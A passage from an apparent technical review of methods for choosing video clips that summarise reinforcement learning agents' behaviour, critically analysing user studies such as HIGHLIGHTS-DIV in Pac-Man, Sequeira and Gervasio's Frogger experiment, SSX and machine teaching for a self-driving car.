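HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly outperformed plain HIGHLIGHTS in only the hardest of the three comparisons, between agents trained for 200 and 400 games. There, people's odds of choosing the better agent were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (p = 0.007). As a hypothetical example, if 50% had chosen correctly with plain HIGHLIGHTS, about 81% would have done so with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Across all three comparisons, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips.

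On the hardest pair, people did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS than participants in the first experiment had, which widens the gap between the two kinds of summary. Amir and Amir argue that inattention should have hurt performance with both kinds, since the same people saw both. The gap also remained significant when they pooled the HIGHLIGHTS results from the two experiments.

The reasons participants gave are more informative than the odds ratio. They often mentioned that the 200-game agent's summary included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man. One participant wrote that this player "gets caught by the ghosts at least once" and so the other might be better. Others noticed the 400-game agent eating ghosts. It makes sense that a more varied selection would include a failure, since plain HIGHLIGHTS gives hopeless positions low priority.

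Still, one capture is weak evidence about an agent. Ghosts presumably catch the 400-game agent too, and if its summary had shown the capture instead, the same reasoning would have led people to the wrong answer. Since everyone apparently saw the same selected clips again, the result may depend heavily on which summary happened to include a capture.

Confidence again followed accuracy only loosely. People were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, where they were also more often right, and on the easiest pair, where their accuracy didn't differ significantly. When asked which summary was more helpful, they leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for the 400-game agent (p = 0.1) and had no preference for the 2,000-game agent.

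### Scoring the whole set

Sequeira and Gervasio use a rule that scores the spread of the whole set. Their framework first picks candidates for a particular reason, such as how often the agent meets a state. Once the summary has k clips and another candidate arrives, the framework considers all k + 1 and keeps the k clips with the largest value of

max d(sᵢ, sⱼ) × min d(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where d is the distance between two states, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The maximum is the distance between the two least similar clips and the minimum is the distance between the two most similar. Suppose four candidates lie at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on some scale, and there is room for three:

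| Clips kept | Largest distance | Smallest distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The smallest distance penalises near-duplicates. Adding up the distances alone would not, because {0, 0.5, 1} and {0, 0.1, 1} both total 2. With the product, two identical clips reduce the score to zero.

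The product depends only on the closest and farthest pairs, which is a weakness in larger sets. {0, 0.1, 0.2, 1} and {0, 0.1, 0.5, 1} both score 0.1, although the second covers the range better. The order of arrival also still matters. If candidates arrive at 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 1, the rule drops 0.5 when 0.3 arrives and can't get it back. It finishes with {0, 0.6, 1}, which scores 0.4 instead of the possible 0.5.

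The two methods also use distance differently. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV uses it only to choose which existing clip to compare with the new one, then keeps whichever is more important. Sequeira and Gervasio's rule selects clips by distance, so a freak event can be included just because nothing else resembles it. They limit this by choosing among candidates that already qualify for another reason.

In the experiment with the game Frogger, the distance between two moments was the difference in their game scores, a measure chosen to get clips from different stages of the game. Under this definition, two nearly identical road crossings count as very different if one comes early in the game and the other late, while a road crossing and a river crossing at the same score count as identical. The paper mentions visual difference and distance in time as alternatives.

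### Choosing from groups of states

Another way to spread the selection is to group the states first and then choose from each group, as Huang and colleagues did with the critical states in their driving study. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* presents one such method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX). It treats two states as close if the policy readily moves from one to the other, even if they look nothing alike.

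SSX works in three steps:

1. It finds the most likely path between every pair of states under the policy. Each single step has length −log f, where f is the probability of that step. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is also the most probable one.
2. It sorts the states into groups, so that the policy moves easily within a group. For each state s in a group Φ, it counts how many of the most likely paths out of the group pass through s. This count, C(s, Φ), is high for a doorway and low for the corner of a room. The grouping favours placing a state where its count is high.
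3. Within each group, it selects "strategic states", which many paths pass through and which are far from one another.

In Four Rooms, a game in which the agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid to reach a goal, the groups matched the four rooms almost exactly. The strategic states were the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal room, the method's first choice was the door that leads straight there.

To select strategic states g₁, …, gₘ in the third step, SSX maximises

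Σᵢ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σᵢ<ⱼ max(γ(gᵢ, gⱼ), γ(gⱼ, gᵢ)).

The first sum rewards states that lie on many paths out of the group. The second penalises choosing states that are close together, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The paper defines γ only as the "value" of the most likely path between two states. The penalty spreads the states out only if this value is the path's probability, so that nearby states have a high γ.

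Suppose a room has three doors (the numbers are invented). Door X lies on 100 paths, Y on 90 and Z on 40. The path probability is 0.9 between X and Y, and 0.1 between Z and either of the others. With λ = 100, SSX would choose as follows:

| Doors already chosen | Gain from X | Gain from Y | Gain from Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 40 | X |
| X | – | 90 − 90 = 0 | 40 − 10 = 30 | Z |
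| X, Z | – | 90 − 90 − 10 = −10 | – | Stop |

Door Y is nearly as busy as X, but its gain falls from 90 to 0 once X is in the set, and then to −10 as the set grows further. An objective is submodular if the gain from adding an item never rises as the set grows. This objective is submodular because each state already in the set can only add to the penalty on a new one.

Submodularity is the paper's justification for choosing greedily, one state at a time, instead of checking every possible set. The best-known guarantee for greedy selection, that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, requires both submodularity and an objective that never falls when a state is added. This objective can fall, as the last row shows, so submodularity alone doesn't establish that greedy selection works well here, though it may.

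The choice of λ matters a good deal. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* used 50 in Four Rooms but only 0.1 in a small version of Pac-Man. If γ is a probability, the penalty for any pair in Pac-Man is at most 0.1. The path counts are whole numbers, so unless the implementation rescales them, the penalty can do little more than break ties. Most of the variety in the Pac-Man explanations would then come from the grouping.

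The method also covers only part of the agent's behaviour. Pac-Man has too many states to group them all, so SSX used only those within eight moves of a starting position. The selection therefore shows a range of what might happen next from that position, and a viewer would need explanations from many starting positions to see the agent's behaviour as a whole.

The user study tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do. One Pac-Man agent had learned to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost. Participants saw ten SSX explanations and ten from a method called Viper-D, which shows decision-tree rules next to maps of where Pac-Man, the ghost and the power pellet might be. For each explanation, they answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". The researchers received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five as probable duplicates.

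People identified the goal more accurately with SSX than with Viper-D (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of SSX's explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of Viper-D's. They also rated SSX as more complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable.

This is decent evidence that people find example states easier to read than rules. It is little evidence about the effect of variation, since the two methods differed in almost every respect and no group saw states chosen without the grouping or the distance penalty. The researchers left out HIGHLIGHTS because it needs Q-values and because the states it treats as important are not necessarily ones the agent aims for. A viewer who correctly identifies that an agent hunts ghosts may still not know how often it catches one.

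### Important and varied clips against typical ones

Huber and colleagues ran a larger study of 133 participants that compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with clips of states the agent was likely to meet. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, one received rewards only for eating power pellets, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Unlike the earlier agents, all three were neural networks.

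The researchers sampled uniformly from each agent's recorded play to get the likely states. Because a single sample could be unrepresentative by chance, they made ten such summaries and assigned them to participants at random. This is a better control than a single random summary.

Half the participants also saw saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's choice. The design therefore had four groups of 33 or 34 people:

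| | No saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 33 | 34 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 33 | 33 |

To make a map, the method starts from the network's Q-value for the chosen action and works backwards, dividing that value among the neurons that contributed to it until each pixel has a share. Huber and colleagues simplified the maps by following only the largest contributor through the network's middle layers. They also scrambled the network layer by layer and found that the maps depended on what it had learned, but reflected the last layers too little. As a result, a map does not clearly separate the reasons for one action from those for another.

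Each participant did two tasks. In the first, they described an agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as power pellets or ghosts. Two of the researchers had written down the correct answers beforehand. In the second, participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips picked the important objects more accurately than people who saw likely states, and were more satisfied with what they had seen. This held with and without saliency maps. Without maps, they also chose the better agent more often. Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of states mattered more than adding maps.

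The maps made no statistically significant difference, though there were two hints of a benefit. Among people who saw likely states, those who also had maps tended to choose between agents better (p < 0.1), and did about as well as people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Maps also seemed to improve written descriptions of strategy, but only with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. For instance, people with maps more often recognised that the agent relied on Pac-Man's own position.

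Most participants never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that coloured areas are hard to follow in a moving video, even when people can pause it, and that non-experts don't know how to interpret them. One participant couldn't tell whether an AI that looked around the board was better than one that concentrated on a small area. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites the disappointing results as a reason to try a different kind of explanation.

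The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in this study cannot be credited to variation, because its clips were both more important and more varied than the likely ones, and there was no plain HIGHLIGHTS group to separate the two effects. Random samples also have some variety. The earlier experiment by Amir and Amir is the better test of variation because both of its selected summaries used the same importance score. In that experiment, the gain appeared for one of the three pairs of agents.

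### What spreading a fixed budget costs

Spreading a fixed number of clips leaves fewer for each kind of situation, and the loss of precision is easy to calculate. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of situations of some kind, and a viewer sees n randomly chosen clips of that kind, the observed success rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, five clips of one kind give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/5) = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. One clip gives 0.49. With a budget of ten clips and the same success rate for every kind, the figures are:

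| Kinds of situation | Clips of each | Standard error for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.49 |

The summary would need 25 clips to keep the error at 0.22 for each of five kinds of situation. Even that error is large for someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

A viewer who sees a single success also can't easily tell whether the agent succeeds 60% or 95% of the time. If the viewer initially considers both rates equally likely, one success raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, and five in a row raise it to 91%.

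But spreading can improve the viewer's estimate of the agent's overall success rate. Suppose the agent faces five equally common kinds of situation, in which it succeeds 100%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, so its overall rate is 60%. Five clips drawn at random from all its behaviour estimate this rate with a standard error of 22 percentage points. Drawing one random clip of each kind reduces the error to 16 points, because the sample can no longer contain too many easy or hard situations. Five clips of only the last kind would make the viewer underestimate the overall rate by 50 points on average. So it makes sense to spread the clips if the viewer wants an overall impression, and to concentrate them if the viewer needs to know about one particular danger.

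These calculations assume that the clips of each kind are chosen at random. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV favours the most important state among similar ones, which may be easier or harder than the rest, so even a large number of its clips could give a biased estimate. The calculations also count each clip only as a success or failure, but people can learn more from a clip, such as whether the agent escaped by one square or comfortably.

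If the limit is viewing time, shorter clips are another option. Halving the 40-step clips in Amir and Amir's experiments would allow ten clips in the same 200 steps. But if each clip still ran for ten steps after its important state, the lead-up would shrink from 29 steps to nine, and viewers might no longer see how Pac-Man got into trouble.

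## An experiment with too little and too much variation

Sequeira and Gervasio compared what people concluded from summaries with different amounts of variation. They made 11 types of summary for each of three agents. The least varied had four clips chosen for the same reason, and the most varied had six clips, each chosen for a different reason. They checked viewers' judgements against the agents' measured performance. Summaries at both extremes misled people, and some in between did better. The study gives fairly good evidence against showing only one kind of moment, but much weaker evidence that six kinds are too many.

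### Three agents with different weaknesses

The agents played a version of the arcade game Frogger. A frog starts on a strip of grass at the bottom of the screen, crosses a busy road to a second strip of grass, and then crosses a river by jumping between floating logs. When two frogs have reached the lilypads at the top, the player moves up a level and the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, if the frog falls into the river or rides a log off the screen, or if the player uses up the 100 moves allowed for a level.

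An agent could see only what lay in each of the four directions, such as a car, a log or water. It gained 5,000 points for reaching a lilypad and normally lost 200 for a death. Sequeira and Gervasio tuned the "optimised" agent to play well and gave each of the other two a fault. The "high-vision" agent noticed cars at two to three times the normal distance, which made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves. The "fear-water" agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, so it learned to stay out of the water and never reached a lilypad.

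The table shows how they did in 2,000 test games each.

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.73 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.16 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.00 |

The best agent lost by far the most lives in the river, presumably because it crossed the river most often. A clip of a frog drowning is therefore a sign of the best agent, though a viewer could easily think it shows the worst one.

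### Seven reasons for choosing a clip

Sequeira and Gervasio used seven selection criteria, which they computed from records of the agent's play:

- **Frequent and rare situations.** These are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
- **Certain and uncertain choices.** A choice is certain if the agent nearly always takes the same action in that state. The measure is the evenness of its past actions, −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N, where p(a) is the share of visits on which it took action a and N is the number of actions. An agent that went up on 98% of visits and left on 2% scores 0.07. One that split its visits 40, 30, 20 and 10% among the four directions scores 0.92.
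- **Maxima and minima.** The value of a state is its highest Q-value. A maximum is a state worth at least as much as any state that the agent has reached from it in one step, and a minimum is a state worth no more than any of them.
- **Sequences.** A sequence starts at a minimum and follows the agent's most likely path to a maximum. If there are several maxima, the method multiplies the probability of reaching each by its value and picks the largest product. It would prefer a 50% chance of reaching a state worth 3,000 to a 20% chance of reaching one worth 5,000.

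These criteria also tended to pick out different parts of the screen. For the optimised agent, the maxima showed the frog on a log facing a lilypad, and the certain choices were mostly on the river. The uncertain choices were mainly on the road, with cars trapping the frog near the edge. The minima included the starting position, where a new frog appears after a death or a success.

Maxima are good moments only by the agent's own estimate. The fear-water agent's highest-valued state was at the left edge of the middle grass, with water ahead and a car behind, which a viewer would hardly recognise as an achievement. The high-vision agent had only two maxima, so a summary of four had to repeat at least one.

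Sequeira and Gervasio computed certainty and frequency over 2,000 training games as well as the 2,000 test games, but took the clips only from the test games. The agent may have tried every action in a state early in training and settled on one later, so a clip of an "uncertain" choice could show it acting decisively.

Six of the 11 summary types consisted of four clips of one kind: maxima, minima, certain, uncertain, frequent or rare. Another three combined two opposite kinds, with two clips of each. The all-types summary had one clip of each of the six kinds, and the last type was a single sequence. Within a kind, the rule described earlier spread the clips over different game scores. Ordinary clips lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds, so most summaries had 84 steps and the all-types summary had 126. A sequence could last up to 80 steps.

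### What viewers saw and how they answered

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $7.50. They excluded five who had rushed the survey or done badly on a quiz about the rules, which left 77. Each person saw six of the 11 summary types, chosen at random, so between 36 and 50 people judged each type.

For each type, people watched videos of all three agents side by side, with the score, level and remaining lives hidden. They then answered five questions:

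1. In which regions (river, middle grass, road or bottom grass) does each player normally spend more time?
2. In which regions does each player need more practice?
3. Is the player capable of reaching advanced levels? (1 to 5)
4. Does the player need help to be better at the game? (1 to 5)
5. How confident are you in your answers? (1 to 5)

Sequeira and Gervasio asked people to judge how well each player could play in general, not just in the clips. They called the agents "players" so that people would believe humans were playing. They also said that the players changed each time, although the same three agents appeared throughout. People may judge a human player differently from a program, for instance by assuming that someone who can cross a river can also learn to cross a road faster.

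Showing three agents together makes them easy to rank, but it can distort people's judgements of how capable each one is. The high-vision agent looks competent next to an agent that never reaches a lilypad. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that the best and worst agents on the screen may have set people's expectations.

The type of summary had a statistically significant effect on ratings for both the "advanced levels" and "needs help" questions for every agent (p < 0.01). It accounted for very roughly 32% to 40% of the variation in ratings of the optimised and high-vision agents, but only 7% for the fear-water agent. However, the statistical test treats all answers as independent, even though each person answered for six types of summary.

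### How to read the scores

Whether the ratings were accurate is harder to determine. Sequeira and Gervasio rescaled the ratings and the agents' performance to run from 0 to 1, treated each as a bell curve, and measured how far apart the two curves were. They compared ratings of "advanced levels" with the average level reached, and "needs help" with lives lost per game. Their measure was the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical curves and close to 1 for curves that hardly overlap:

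H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations.

A difference in spread raises H even if the means agree. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 for viewers' ratings and 0.08 for the agent's levels (invented numbers). H is then 0.49 even if the average rating is exactly right. Viewers can therefore seem wrong by this measure only because they disagree with one another more than the agent's performance varies.

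This probably explains the scores for the fear-water agent, which were 0.98 or 0.99 for every summary and both questions. It finished every test game on level 1 with no lives left, so its performance had no spread. When one of the standard deviations is close to zero, H is close to 1 whatever people answer. If the agent's spread is 1/5,000 of the viewers' spread, H is 0.99 even when the means are equal. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that this agent's behaviour was too limited for any summary to bring out differences. The small effect of summary type on its ratings supports that, but the high H scores are not evidence for or against it.

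The other scores use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also runs from 0 (identical) to 1. It compares two sets of shares, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The shares are divided among the three agents for rankings, and among the four regions for the questions about regions. Sequeira and Gervasio turned ratings into shares using a Boltzmann distribution, in which each share is proportional to exp(x/T), where x is the average rating and T, the "temperature", sets how strongly small differences count. Average ratings of 3.5 and 3.2 become shares of 57% and 43% with T = 1, and 95% and 5% with T = 0.1.

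Sequeira and Gervasio don't report the temperature, but it must have been low. If T were 1 and every viewer had given the high-vision agent a 5 and the other two a 1, the score for ranking the agents by level would have been 0.74, but the summary of rare moments scored 0.92. A high ranking score therefore shows people got the order wrong, or nearly wrong, but their ratings may have differed only slightly.

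The table gives the scores for the two agents whose performance varied, followed by the scores for ranking all three. Lower is better.

| Summary | Level, optimised (H) | Level, high-vision (H) | Help, optimised (H) | Help, high-vision (H) | Ranking by level (JSD) | Ranking by help (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
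| Certain | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
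| All types | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

### Clips of only one kind

The scores show how far people's ratings were from an agent's level, but not whether they were too high or too low. Sequeira and Gervasio say that people seem to have underestimated the optimised agent when they saw only minima or only uncertain choices. The high-vision agent's low average level of 2.0 implies that people overestimated it. The optimised agent averaged 4.6, so the scale must extend to at least level 5, which puts the high-vision agent in the bottom quarter. Ratings very far from its level would almost have to be too high.

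People therefore probably overestimated how far the high-vision agent could get when they saw only maxima (0.95), only certain choices (0.91) or only rare situations (0.96). The first two kinds of clips mostly showed the agent doing well on the river and left out its hesitation on the road. The rare clips had a similar bias because the agent usually crossed on the right, so its rare situations were on logs near the left edge. Someone choosing rare moments to expose the agent's weaknesses would instead have shown it near the lilypads.

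The best type of clip differed between the two agents. Maxima gave the most accurate impression of the optimised agent's level (0.27) but nearly the least accurate impression of the high-vision agent's (0.95). Minima were the worst choice for the optimised agent (0.56) and the best for the high-vision agent (0.48). You would need to know how good the agent is before you could choose between favourable and unfavourable clips, but that is what users are supposed to learn from the summary.

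The ranking results are less damaging to one-sided summaries. Clips of choices the agent was certain about ranked the agents about as well as any other type, with scores of 0.09 for level and 0.02 for help, even though they misrepresented the high-vision agent's level. Clips that make every agent look better can leave their order unchanged. So Sequeira and Gervasio's warning about showing only good moments applies much less to choosing between agents than to judging how capable one is.

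People who saw clips of frequent situations ranked the agents perfectly by level (error 0.00) but badly by how much help they needed (error 0.73). Sequeira and Gervasio trace the second error to the high-vision and fear-water agents. People presumably thought the high-vision agent needed the most help, perhaps because its clips showed it dithering among cars.

### Pairs of opposites

Summaries that combined two kinds of clip were as long as summaries of one kind, so comparing them is a fair test of adding variation. The clearest gain came from combining frequent and rare situations. Frequent clips alone scored 0.73 for ranking by help, and rare clips alone scored 0.92 for ranking by level. Using two clips of each kind lowered both scores to 0.06.

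Pairing maxima with minima also helped. The pair scored 0.10 for ranking by level, compared with 0.28 and 0.51 for its halves alone, and 0.04 for help, almost as good as the 0.03 for maxima alone. But certain and uncertain choices together scored 0.23 for level, worse than certain choices (0.09) or uncertain ones (0.04) alone. Mixing opposites helped in two of the three cases, and helped most where each half had produced its own serious mistake.

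The questions about regions also partly favour frequent and rare situations. The next table shows how far people's answers were from where each agent spent its time or died.

| Summary | Time: optimised | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
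| Certain | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
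| All types | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Summaries that paired frequent with rare situations did very well at showing where the optimised and high-vision agents needed practice (0.01 and 0.04), but worse at showing where agents spent their time. Their score for time, averaged over the three agents, was 0.28, seventh of the 11. The pair of certain and uncertain choices came first at 0.15. Sequeira and Gervasio reasonably recommend the frequency criterion for an overall impression of an agent, but no pair was best on every question.

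The figures for practice also depend on a doubtful benchmark. It counts deaths in each region but leaves out lives lost to the move limit, which were 70% of the high-vision agent's losses. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it avoided the river, so by this benchmark it needed no practice there. Yet Sequeira and Gervasio themselves say it had the most difficulty jumping onto logs, so a viewer who sensibly recommended river practice would have been marked wrong. That may be why every summary scored 0.44 or worse for this agent.

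A similar problem may make the pairs look better than they are on the "needs help" question. If the scale ran from no lives lost to three, the optimised agent's average of 1.73 becomes 0.58, and the neutral answer ("neither agree nor disagree") becomes 0.5. A viewer who recognised a strong player and firmly denied that it needed help would have scored worse than one who had no opinion. Summaries that mix good and bad moments may well produce lukewarm answers, so the low scores for two of the pairs (0.04 each) could partly reflect indecision. The ranking scores are better evidence for the pairs because giving a lukewarm answer about every agent doesn't put them in order.

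### One clip of every kind

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the all-types summary gave people a poor understanding of the agents, although one might have expected it to be ideal. People who saw it had the lowest average confidence. They ranked the agents badly by level (0.52), mainly because of errors about the high-vision agent, and their score for ranking by help was the third worst (0.24). Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety of moments confused people, and argue that people underestimated the agents because half the clips showed rare situations or uncertain choices.

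The second explanation doesn't distinguish this summary from the pairs. Its six clips included one rare clip and one uncertain one, so half were unfavourable only if the minimum counts too. By that count, half the clips in every pair were also unfavourable. Underestimation also fits only some of the results. The distance of 0.75 for the high-vision agent's level suggests that people overestimated it, for the same reason as before.

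The all-types summary did reasonably well on several questions. It scored 0.38 and 0.75 on the levels of the two better agents, close to the pairs' 0.31 to 0.35 and 0.71 to 0.73. It scored 0.09 on how much help the optimised agent needed, better than every single-kind summary, and came second on where the agents spent their time, with an average of 0.17. It clearly failed only at ranking the agents by level, where the low temperature may have turned a small difference in ratings into a large score. Sequeira and Gervasio give no margins of error for any of these distances, so it's hard to tell how many of the gaps are due to chance.

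The evidence on confidence is also weak. The overall effect of summary type had a p-value of 0.047, above the study's threshold of 0.01. The largest pairwise difference was between the sequence, which people were most confident about, and the all-types summary (p = 0.00075). But 11 types make 55 pairs. If that p-value is uncorrected, it would need to be below 0.00018 (0.01 divided by 55) to meet the threshold after correction for all the pairs.

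Even if the difference is real, low confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because people who ranked the agents badly had good reason to be unsure. People who watched the sequence ranked the agents well (0.12 and 0.02), but they misjudged the high-vision agent's level about as badly as those who saw only certain choices. It may be easy to feel sure after watching a single smooth run from difficulty to success.

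The all-types summary also differed from the pairs in several ways, any of which could have caused its poor ranking. It had six clips instead of four, ran 50% longer, and drew on six criteria instead of two, with one clip per criterion instead of two. The extra length should have helped, which slightly supports the view that variety did the harm. But with one clip per criterion, a single odd moment could also have shaped the viewer's impression of that side of the agent's play. Six unexplained kinds of moment are plausibly hard to combine into one picture, but this experiment can't separate that problem from having too few examples of each.

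### Follow-up work

Frogger suited this method because the agents could see very little. Across 4,000 games, no agent encountered more than 390 different observations, so counting visits was easy. An agent that works from screen images may almost never see exactly the same input twice. In two later papers, the researchers adapted their approach to agents that use neural networks.

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) computed five measures at each step for an agent in a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) increased the number of measures to seven and added two tasks, a simulated hopping robot and the arcade game Breakout. Some of the measures, such as the value of a state and the agent's confidence in its choice, resemble the Frogger criteria.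 "Riskiness" is ideally the gap between the best and worst Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS also uses.

"Familiarity" replaces frequency. The method trains several models to predict the next state and measures how much their predictions differ, which should be more in situations the agent has rarely encountered. This requires the agent's training method to learn such models, and only the hopping robot's training method did so. The other two tasks therefore had no counterpart to frequency, the criterion that had looked most useful in Frogger.

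Both papers also group whole runs by their scores on these measures, which would be a natural way to build a varied summary. Such a summary would depend heavily on the number of groups. In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball and knock bricks out of a wall, and a run ends when the agent loses a life. For this game, 14 groups scored best on a standard statistical criterion, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five because this gave a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes.

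| What happens in the runs | Runs out of 1,000 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, little progress | 451 | 11.5 |
| Early in the game, good progress | 226 | 318.4 |
| Ball gets above the wall and destroys it from there | 70 | 359.0 |
| Late in the game, last few bricks remain | 190 | 29.3 |
| Late in the game, same miss every time | 63 | 37.0 |

For the StarCraft task, Sequeira and colleagues posted videos of sample runs from each group online. One of the seven groups contained only three of the 1,000 runs, so a summary with one run per group would give a seventh of its length to behaviour seen in 0.3% of runs. In the Breakout table, the five group averages have a mean of 151, while the agent's true average is 110. A viewer who saw one run from each group and weighted them equally would therefore overestimate the agent's average by 37%.

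Both papers cite the Frogger study as evidence that diverse criteria helped people understand the agents, but neither mentions that the all-types summary did poorly. Neither paper includes a user study, and *IxDRL* is for experts who design agents. Saulières nevertheless lists *IxDRL* with the Frogger study among the methods that summarise a policy by showing sequences.

No one seems to have replicated the Frogger study or run an experiment that changes only the amount of variation. Researchers could run such an experiment by showing every participant twelve clips, half of them unfavourable, and varying only whether the clips come from two, four or six criteria.

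## Selecting clips from a model of how the viewer generalises

The Frogger summaries mixed several reasons for choosing a clip, but nobody had predicted what viewers would conclude from the mixture. Machine teaching starts from that prediction. It assumes a model of how a viewer forms expectations from examples, then searches for the examples from which the modelled viewer would best reconstruct the policy. A clip is worth including if it makes this viewer's expectations more accurate, even if it looks like the others. Most experiments on machine teaching ask people to predict what an agent will do in a new situation rather than judge its competence.

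### Teaching people how a car drives

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted to help passengers anticipate what a self-driving car would do. The car's behaviour depends on how it makes trade-offs, such as between keeping its distance and getting ahead. A passenger who has a feel for these trade-offs can predict what the car will do in traffic they have never seen it handle. Working out an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and here the viewer does it by watching clips. Some clips help much more than others. A clip of the car speeding up to cut in front of another reveals far more about its trade-offs than a clip of it on an empty motorway, where cautious and aggressive cars both keep their lane at the speed limit.

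The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. If θ stands for the weights, a viewer who has seen clips ξ₁ to ξₙ believes

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

The algorithm adds up to ten clips, each time choosing the one that most increases the probability of the true weights. The choice depends on P(ξ | θ), how plausible the viewer would find a clip ξ if the weights were θ. For a perfect reasoner, this is 1 if the clip shows the best path under θ, and 0 otherwise. For such a viewer, one clip eliminated every wrong set of candidate weights, so the algorithm showed only that clip.

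Real people can't tell a perfect path from a nearly perfect one, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of the viewer that allow for this. The most successful model rules out a set of weights only if the best path under those weights is, on average, more than a certain distance from the path in the clip.

They tested the models in a simulator with three lanes and one other car. Three kinds of traffic gave the car a real choice:

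| Situation | One strategy | The opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The car must move right, and another car is in that lane | Speed up and merge in front | Slow down and merge behind |
| A car is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it | Change lanes and pass |
| A car is close behind | Change lanes | Speed up |

The study included 161 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, after excluding inattentive participants. Each person saw the clips chosen under one model, then picked the car's path from four options in six new situations and rated their confidence. Confidence ratings counted as positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

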